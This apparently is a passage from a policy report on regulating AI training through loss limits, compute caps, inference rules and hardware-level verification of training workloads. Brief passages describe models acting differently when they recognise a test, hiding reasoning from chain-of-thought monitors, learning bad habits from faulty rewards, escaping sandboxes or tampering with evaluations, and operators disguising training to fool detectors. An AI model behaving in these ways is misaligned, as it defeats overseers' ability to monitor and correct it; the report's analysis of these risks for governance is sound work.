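Regulators could prevent some of this by fixing the test text, its format and when developers measure the loss. Fixing the timing is difficult because, as the K2 Team's mid-training showed, pretraining has no clear end. If the limit applied at the end of pretraining, a company could stop early, record an acceptable loss, and continue the same kind of training under another name. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the lowest loss the model reached at any stage, including reinforcement learning, so it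 would no longer be a limit on pretraining alone.

### The push towards reinforcement learning

If a limit on pretraining kept developers from improving their base models, they would try to get more out of the ones they had. Kaplan expects them to combine smaller, cheaper base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and perhaps to slip next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. No such limit exists yet, so this is a prediction about incentives, but the flat losses of 2024 and 2025 show that the strategy can work.

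He argues that limiting pretraining alone could make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and training more heavily on them would magnify the effect of any faulty reward. In his experience, stronger base models also generalise better from training meant to align them.

For evidence he offers the misalignment scores of four recent Claude models that Anthropic put through post-training at about the same time. The scores come from automated audits, and lower is better. They fall as the base model gets larger:

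- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved well for the auditors. But test awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about what was expected of them in a test obeyed warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Fable's awareness therefore makes its score less certain, but doesn't show that the score is too good.

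More importantly, the scores don't test Kaplan's prediction. Under a loss limit, the choice would be between a large base model with moderate reinforcement learning and a small one that needed much more reinforcement learning to reach the same ability. Anthropic compared four models of different ability, which is too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them. A misalignment score alone also doesn't reflect that a somewhat better-behaved model can do more harm if it is much more capable.

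Pachocki's supporters can point to a competing risk from stronger base models, which can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This weakens the monitoring that both companies depend on. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to. But he argues that developers can also use these stronger base models to build stronger monitors. IT之家 reports that he expects such monitors to help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

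Whether a limit on pretraining alone would make AI safer therefore depends on which problem grows faster: models hiding their reasoning or models learning bad habits from faulty rewards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison that settles this. But if the limit did not restrict reinforcement learning, developers would do more of the training that both companies felt they had to pause in 2026, which is a strong argument against adopting the limit by itself.

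### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit needs a measurement that is comparable across companies. Loss per token isn't, because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so the model's loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it:

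bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, which works out to 0.289 bits per byte. Another company's tokenizer splits the same text into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.95 per token, or 0.274 bits per byte. The second model predicts the text better, even though its loss per token is higher. A similar problem may affect comparisons within OpenAI, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve isn't adjusted for the change.

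The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki chose this data because OpenAI relies on it most, and he admits that it is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If it were used as a shared standard, a rival whose model had seen less code in OpenAI's style would probably record a higher loss for the same general ability, and so have more room under the limit.

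Microsoft has shown that base models from different companies can be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, reported in a statement quoted by thezvi that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the data, and Suleyman called that access a special case. He expects the industry to need bits per byte and other test sets.

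A neutral body could hold a private collection of text from many fields and test every company's base models on it. This would reduce manipulation, because developers wouldn't know exactly which text to make their models do badly on. The body would need access to models before release, which companies guard closely.

### What each company stands to gain

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the losses shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but the company may also benefit. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI wanted to stay in the news and become the reference point for others. An industry standard based on a figure OpenAI has tracked for years would suit it well. But OpenAI's November model is already close to the range Pachocki singled out, so an early limit would soon restrict OpenAI itself.

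Anthropic had been more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Kaplan released the loss curve a month later, after public pressure. By then Anthropic also had new shareholders, because it had listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

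Kaplan's preference for capability scores doesn't obviously favour his employer, Anthropic, since a limit on those scores might restrict Anthropic first. On Anthropic's own index, its released model Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal setup and OpenAI's only as the public can use it. But Anthropic would know the details of its index better than anyone else, just as OpenAI would know the details of perplexity best.

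Anthropic has also restricted its own pretraining, despite Kaplan's doubts about singling it out. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, as a business risk, and that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. A legal limit on loss would at least give inspectors a number to verify.

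No other developer had publicly agreed to OpenAI's limits when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reported on them. Microsoft's promise to share its pretraining progress does not commit it to stop at a set level. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true but has little bearing on a limit, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many schemes to slow development.

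### Other things to measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

- a capability score such as the ECI, which developers calculate after reinforcement learning
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access to unreleased models
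- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and, according to Tech Trenches, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt, so the company has to decide which research qualifies.

These measures would have caught o3, but most of them come late. A capability score requires a trained model, whereas a developer can measure loss before any reinforcement learning begins. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count does not. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, given how many of the year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. It is therefore sensible to use a loss level to trigger closer supervision, and to use capability tests during and after reinforcement learning to decide whether the work may continue.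 A company would also have less reason to manipulate its loss if crossing the level led to an inspection rather than a halt.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies spend on all work that makes AI more capable, not only pretraining. A developer would gain nothing by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both would use up the same allowance. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they largely ignore activities that need little compute. Someone would still have to decide which experiments, generated data and internal use of models count as making AI more capable.

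## Inference, data generation and research experiments

Westover and Sheffield's proposed limit on all compute that makes AI more capable would cover a lot of work outside training runs. Companies run finished models for customers and their own staff, use them to generate data, and test new methods on small models. Most laws don't count most of this work as training, though part of it contributes to the next model.

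### What happens outside a training run

Two of these uses, extended reasoning and repeated sampling, use more compute to produce one answer. In extended reasoning, a model writes a long chain of working before it answers. In repeated sampling, it makes many separate attempts, and a person or program picks one or combines them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls extended reasoning "sequential" and repeated sampling "parallel" scaling.

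| Use of compute | Changes the weights of the model in use | How it can feed a later model |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | No | The company trains on the conversations |
| Extended reasoning | No | The company trains on the written reasoning |
| Repeated sampling | No | The company keeps the best attempts as training data |
| Agents working inside the company | No | They write code, run experiments and produce data |
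| Generating data | No | The data becomes training text |
| Experiments on new methods | Only in small test models | Researchers or agents apply what they learn |

Entries in the last column can change after a company has used the compute. A customer's conversation is ordinary service when it takes place, but it becomes training data if the company trains on it months later. A law that separates these uses therefore needs records of what happens to the outputs.

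### How inference can replace training

The benefit of repeated sampling follows from simple probability. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The correct attempt still has to be identified. A set of tests can do this for a computer program, but nothing similar exists for an essay. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore expects extra inference to help most where a solution can be checked objectively. He also expects it to help with tasks that take people a long time.

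The smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models roughly caught up with the larger one by generating more text, but an older test gives clearer numbers on the effect of extra compute at inference. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 percent of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI with six attempts at each, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The extra attempts took about 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles.

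In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is efficient for a model's size can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. General ability usually levels off after that. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These estimates come from a 2023 analysis that predates models trained to reason at length, so they may no longer hold.

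### Ord's argument and the cost of inference

Ord argues that substituting inference compute for training compute weakens any rule based on total training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The first model is below both the EU's and California's thresholds, while the second is above both.

The example is uncertain even by his own estimate. He says a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If that rate held over four tenfold increases, the model would perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. The low end is still below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

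The usual reply is that inference is expensive, and a company pays for it with every answer but pays for training only once. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times more inference, each answer takes 10^18 FLOP, so a billion answers would use as much compute as the 10^27 FLOP needed to train the larger model. The most popular services handle billions of queries a day, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note, so replacing training with inference on this scale would make little commercial sense for them.

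Inference compute would be much less of an obstacle for somebody who needed only a thousand answers, perhaps about making a biological weapon. Those answers would take 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what it took to train the small model. Ord warns about this kind of misuse, though the gain might be smaller because no program can check a weapon design as easily as a test suite checks code. A company working on a few hard research problems would also need few answers. The compute required is therefore likely to deter companies from avoiding the law this way in mass-market products, but much less likely to deter anyone with a rare and valuable task.

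A second reply is that inference needs a trained model, which the law may already cover. Ord expects the most capable systems to keep combining large training runs with heavy inference, so he doesn't want to abandon compute thresholds. But Kaplan disclosed that most new Claude models fall below California's threshold, which makes this reply less reassuring. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them.

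Higher inference requirements also limit some dangers. If each copy of a new model needs 100 times as much compute to run, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Stolen weights are also worth less to a thief who wants to run the model widely, because the thief still has to pay for the inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding heavy inference to the training total. Suppose a developer runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at 1,000 times its efficient level of inference. By their exchange rate, that is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training, so the model would count as 10^26 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold. (In their own example, inference rises from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, a factor of 10,000, but they treat it as a factor of 1,000.) But users often choose how long a model reasons or how many attempts it makes, so a model's legal status could depend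 on a customer's settings, which the developer of an open model wouldn't know.

Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pretraining for models that are later trained to use a lot of inference compute, but he worries that it would blur a clear line. Training models to reason at length is now routine, so this threshold would also cover far more models than it seems to, and would become the real threshold for most serious developers. Ord also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's Code of Practice for advanced models already asks developers to take inference compute into account, so they can't judge a model's risk only by its quickest answers.

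### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy starts from his finding that existing compute thresholds, including those in a voluntary UK code, place no obligations on inference. This is right if it means that inference never determines which models these rules cover. But the EU's Code of Practice addresses inference once a model is covered, and his comparison leaves out the internal-use reports that American states require.

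He then rates twenty ways to govern inference directly. Each monitors what a system does, verifies that the records are true, or restricts what the system may do.

| Ansari's rating | Options |
|---|---|
| Deployable now (15) | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and cached tokens separately; recording the region that serves a request; identifying customers; signing tool calls; reporting evaluations; logging sources; showing a model's reasoning; licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting locations; limiting request rates; setting permissions for agents; sandboxing tools; suspending a service |
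| Two to three years away (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a network it activates; proving that a model ran inside secure hardware |
| Five to ten years of research (2) | Mathematical proofs that a stated model produced an output; hardware certificates for each output |
| Speculative (1) | Measuring the energy or cost of each request for regulators |

"Deployable" means only that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology, which may not work as regulation. For example, companies count tokens to bill customers, but a regulator would have to trust their figures. Ansari rated the options himself. A second person independently rated seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

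The ratings look much weaker when Ansari considers whom each option could stop. He judges 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate if an organisation with those resources runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules, because nearly all of them depend on the operator's cooperation. Fine-tuning can also remove protections built into a model, although controls on the provider's own servers may still work.

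These options are therefore a reasonable basis for rules about customers, but they offer little protection against a company that hides its own internal use. They also don't work for an open model run on a private computer, because no provider is there to monitor it. Monitoring individual requests also reveals what people ask, which raises privacy problems that counting training compute does not.

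### Three hard cases

By the ordinary definition, a model that updates its weights while serving customers is being trained. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and then learns from 10^13 tokens of live traffic a month. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each month adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total passes 10^26 during the second month. If the updates count as material modifications, the model then becomes a frontier model under California's definition, even though no one started a new training run.

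The EU case is less clear because Recital 111 refers only to activities before deployment, while the Commission's lifecycle rule also covers the original provider's later training. If every customer has a separately updated copy, each copy's training compute might barely grow even as the copies come to behave very differently. The law should treat weight updates as training wherever they happen, but require safety tests only at regular intervals or after a measured change in behaviour, since testing after every update would be impossible.

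An agent that keeps long notes while its weights stay fixed is performing inference, although it may improve at its job as an employee does. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a commentary on AI research, describes the view that six months of experience might one day fit into the text a model can consult. Its author doubts that such a record can keep growing and thinks models will have to compress what they learn into their weights.

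A compute threshold would count updates to an agent's weights but not the notes it saves, even if both taught the agent the same skill. Counting the notes as training would be a mistake because it would make writing an ordinary file a regulated activity. Safety testers should instead examine the agent together with its notes and tools. Inspectors can also read and delete notes much more easily than they can find the same knowledge in weights.

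When a model's outputs train its successor, the same computation is inference for the old model and data generation for the new one. Ord describes a cycle in which developers use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. With search, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, because training had put much of the benefit of search into its weights.

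Ord wrote in October 2025 that no company had visibly made this cycle work for language models, and that it might stall quickly. If it did work, a law that counted only the compute used to update each new model's weights would miss most of the computation. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data covers much of that computation, but leaves out the compute that trained the earlier model. The rule also doesn't address answers that a company first generated for paying customers and later used for training. Since those answers improve the new model, the compute used to generate them should probably count under the Commission's general test.

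### Internal use for AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run models.

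METR estimated that capability scores at Anthropic had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that unreleased models caused the acceleration. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that companies use their strongest models for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about new abilities very late (Inc. Russia, 2026). The institute concedes that many of its figures come from the companies themselves and that shortages of chips or data could slow progress.

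Existing laws treat internal use mainly as a source of accidents. California, New York and Illinois require companies to summarize the catastrophic risks from internal use, and California defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. A company could show that its research agents were well contained without mentioning that they had doubled the speed of its research.

There is a good case for a separate reporting category to fill this gap. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The UK institute plans draft voluntary standards that cover the transparency of automated research. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have gone further in an open letter that asks the US government to support tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead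 and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

The law would have to specify what companies report, because different measures give very different results. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, on average, while the company's capability scores rose less than twice as fast as before. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or faster individual work may not have sped up the whole company by as much. Broad wording would let each company choose the most flattering measure. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, but the phrase is vague enough that others could easily disagree.

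### What a limit on research compute must define

"Automated research" would be a poor category for a limit. Anthropic reported that Claude did most of the work in 26 percent of its research tasks in August, and that AI played a substantial part in over 90 percent. A limit would cover about a quarter of the company's research tasks or nearly all of them, depending on the definition.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid this problem by limiting compute for all research that makes AI more capable, whether people or agents direct it. Their category includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and internal inference that supports any of these. It also includes customer conversations that the company later trains on. Their figures for how a company might divide its compute are only an illustration:

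| Use | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company would log the user, chips, time and purpose of each job, and which agent started it. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat rented computers and work done by contractors.

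Companies could offset a percentage cap by adding chips. A company limited to 20 percent could do as much research as it did at 66 percent if it had 3.3 times as many chips. A fixed limit on chip-hours would prevent this, but it would favour companies that already used their chips best, and someone would have to keep revising it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement by AI) by a year, which they don't think would be enough by itself.

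The alternative is to restrict which models do the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe a lag, which would let companies use only models older than a set age for AI research, and a freeze, which would bar models above a fixed level of ability. They slightly prefer a cap on compute because it would slow research immediately, but think a combination would work best. Under a lag, officials would not have to sort every experiment by its purpose, but they would still have to decide when a model was doing AI research, since the same coding agent might improve both a training program and a billing system.

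### The objection from safety research

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, which would include a good deal of safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and Kaplan argues that developers need stronger base models to build stronger monitors. Safety research is also growing. OpenAI says the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September.

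Supporters can answer that the cap leaves more room for other safety work. In the illustration, research with little effect on capability rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute. Exempting everything with a safety benefit would also create a large loophole, because companies could describe most improvements in reliability as safety research. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the uncapped category, so outsiders could look for mislabelled work.

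But this doesn't protect research that serves both purposes. It would have to compete for the capped 20 percent with work aimed at better products, and a company under commercial pressure might cut it first. A regulator could reserve part of the cap for such projects and let an outside reviewer decide which ones qualify. The reserved work would still count toward the cap, so calling a project safety research wouldn't give a company any more compute.

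## Which categories an outside inspector can tell apart

A cap on capability research relies on each company to label its own jobs honestly, as does every other distinction in an AI law to some degree. If nobody can tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one, the rule restricts only honest companies, because dishonest ones ignore it.

How much an inspector can check depends partly on who the inspector is. A national regulator can demand documents from a company and punish it for lying. An inspector under an international treaty may face a government that wants to hide a training run, and in that case can't trust data from that government's computers.

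The categories below run roughly from the easiest to check from outside to the hardest.

| Distinction in the law | Evidence an inspector could use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites and small ones | Satellite images, chip sales, power use | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Training and inference | Cloud records, power use, chip-level signals | Reinforcement learning mixes the two |
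| More and less training compute | Company records, cloud billing | Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two |
| Pretraining and post-training | Training logs, saved versions of the model | Both produce similar signals |
| Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation | Code, data records, on-site auditors | The methods share many steps |
| Capability research and other research | Project records, interviews, staff reports | The answer depends on what the work is for |

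### Declared totals and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways to break a compute rule. A company can declare a training run but understate its compute, or it can fail to declare the run at all.

A regulator can check a declared total by comparing the company's two estimates, one from chip use and one from parameters and tokens, with a third based on energy use. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. If a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, its declared total would fall below the EU's threshold, but the mismatch, slightly more than a factor of three, would be too small to count as evidence. A company that falsified all its figures consistently would show no mismatch.

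Cloud billing records are more independent. They show how many chips a customer rented, how fast the connections between them were and how long the rental lasted. A customer that kept tens of thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks has probably trained a large model. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the rental time gives an upper limit on the run's compute, but the records don't show how much of it went to training. They are also less useful when the AI company is its own cloud provider. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable today.

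If a developer doesn't declare a training run, the regulator has no reported figure to check and must first find out who could have carried it out. Cloud providers could identify their largest customers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Either method would identify organizations with enough computing power, but the regulator would still have to show that one of them trained a model.

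As a further check, Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the compute behind a model from its test results. But test results no longer track compute closely enough for this to be reliable. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so a regulator reasoning from its score would probably have inferred a much larger pretraining run than OpenAI carried out.

Reports from employees can help with both problems. EU whistleblower protection already covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employee may also know what a computing job was for, which bills and meters don't record.

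### Inferring the work from the signals

Workload classification is the attempt to infer from computing signals whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. It is possible because training adds a backward pass and a weight update to the steps of inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large cluster, thousands of chips also alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly.

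Ansari cites earlier classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperated. Four studies from 2026 go further. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so they didn't have to trust the chip's own reports (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*).

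Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but recorded only permitted work and flagged whatever looked different, so the method needs no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in the power supply of a simulated data centre.

| Study | What it tested | Result without disguise |
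|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 open models and 25 non-AI jobs on one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | One small model on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

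Despite their good results, these detectors would raise many false alarms at the scale of a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. If 10 of 1,000 chips were training, it would flag about 10 correctly and 30 wrongly. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. That rate is very rough, but across 10,000 chips it would mean more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips, or watch for longer, before accusing anyone.

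Detection becomes less reliable when operators disguise their training, falling to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. Their method also requires chips whose readings the operator can't falsify. An external probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Kimpson's approach also depends on honest recordings. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the "permitted" work, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of a problem.

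All these studies test only whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples were all forms of fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari put fine-tuning and training from scratch in the same class. In the simulated data centres, pretraining had a rhythm of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second and fine-tuning one of 0.3 to 0.7, so a reading of 0.6 could come from either. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted fine-tuning would set off their detector too. The tests therefore support a legal distinction between training and inference, but not one between pretraining and post-training.

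### Why reinforcement learning is a hard case

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training, the two kinds of work that a classifier tries to separate. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes each step as a combination of reading prompts, generating text and updating weights. The text generation, called a rollout, usually runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers. A separate training program then updates the weights and sends them back for the next round of rollouts.

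Most of the time goes into generating rollouts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports, so a five-second recording made at a random moment will usually look like ordinary inference. A continuous recording would include the weight updates if the inspector monitored the right chips. A developer can generate rollouts on one set of chips and update the weights on another, so a recording of only the first set would never show an update.

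An inspector who recognised only the weight updates as training could mistake a large run for a small one. Suppose a model generates four tokens for every one that it trains on. By the usual rules of thumb, generation takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each trained token and the update takes 6. The inspector would count only 6/14 of the total, so a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would appear to have used less than 0.9 × 10^23.

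*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that customers' requests arrive unpredictably, while a trainer launches rollouts in a batch whose contents it already knows. An inspector might look for work that starts and stops in large blocks, with new weights arriving between them. But companies also evaluate models and generate synthetic data in planned batches, so the blocks alone would prove little. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it tested, and nobody yet knows how well such clues would work.

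### The caps in treaty proposals

Several proposed treaties would need these distinctions. In July, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification, and four of them set numerical limits. The strictest of the four is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, whose broad counting rule came up earlier.

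| Proposal | Ban on training above | Rule for post-training | Ban on processing speed above | Monitoring or licensing starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster equal to 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second |
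| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The bans on training differ by a factor of 1,000, but the type of limit matters as much as the number. An inspector can calculate a site's maximum computing speed from the number and type of its chips, without knowing what they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,000 of these chips. At that speed, a developer would have to run the chips at full capacity without interruption for more than three years to reach the proposal's limit of 10^27 FLOP on training. The speed limit therefore largely enforces the compute limit, and it is easier to check.

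A speed limit also restricts harmless work. A company that needed 20,000 chips to serve customers would have to split them up or ask for an exception, even if it never trained a model.

### What a separate post-training cap would need

Scher and colleagues' treaty caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, below its general limit of 10^24, probably because powerful models already exist. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released its weights, which no treaty can undo. If the treaty's only limit were 10^24 FLOP of new computation, anyone with those weights could use almost that much to improve them. That is more than twice what Meta used to fine-tune the model, which was about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by Erben and colleagues' rough estimate. The post-training cap would prevent anyone from repeating fine-tuning on that scale.

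If a treaty instead added the old compute to the new, as the EU does, any further training of Llama 3.1 405B would break the 10^24 limit, even a small correction to its behaviour. A separate cap allows such corrections. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model of that size on about 41 billion tokens, an eighth of what the K2 Team used for fine-tuning.

The name of the lower cap affects what it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a limit on post-training, while Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls it a limit on fine-tuning. If "fine-tuning" is read narrowly, the cap might not cover reinforcement learning.

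To enforce the cap, an inspector would first have to know which weights the run started from. A developer that continued training an old model could claim to be pretraining a new one and get ten times the allowance. Power readings wouldn't expose the lie, but an early saved version of the model might. An untrained model predicts text little better than chance, so an inspector would have reason to be suspicious if a supposedly new model wrote fluent sentences on its first day of training.

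The inspector would also have to add up all the post-training compute used on each model, or a developer could stay under the cap by dividing the work into several runs. That requires a history of every saved version, including those the developer merged later. The treaty would also have to define whether the cap includes rollouts, the outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning, since they could use more than half of a run's compute.

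A power meter would not be enough to measure the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation an inspector could be unable to rule out from a power record. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. In their worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because some number formats let a chip perform more operations in the same time. One schedule they tested hid at least 41 percent. Under many extra conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent.

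Suppose a cluster could perform 10^24 operations in the period under inspection. The tested schedule could hide 4.1 × 10^23 of them, four times the post-training cap. Under the tightest restrictions, the uncertainty would fall to 5.9 × 10^22, below the cap, but on a cluster ten times larger it would exceed the cap again. Chips that counted their own operations would give a better total, but they wouldn't show which model those operations changed. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

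### Finding and registering clusters

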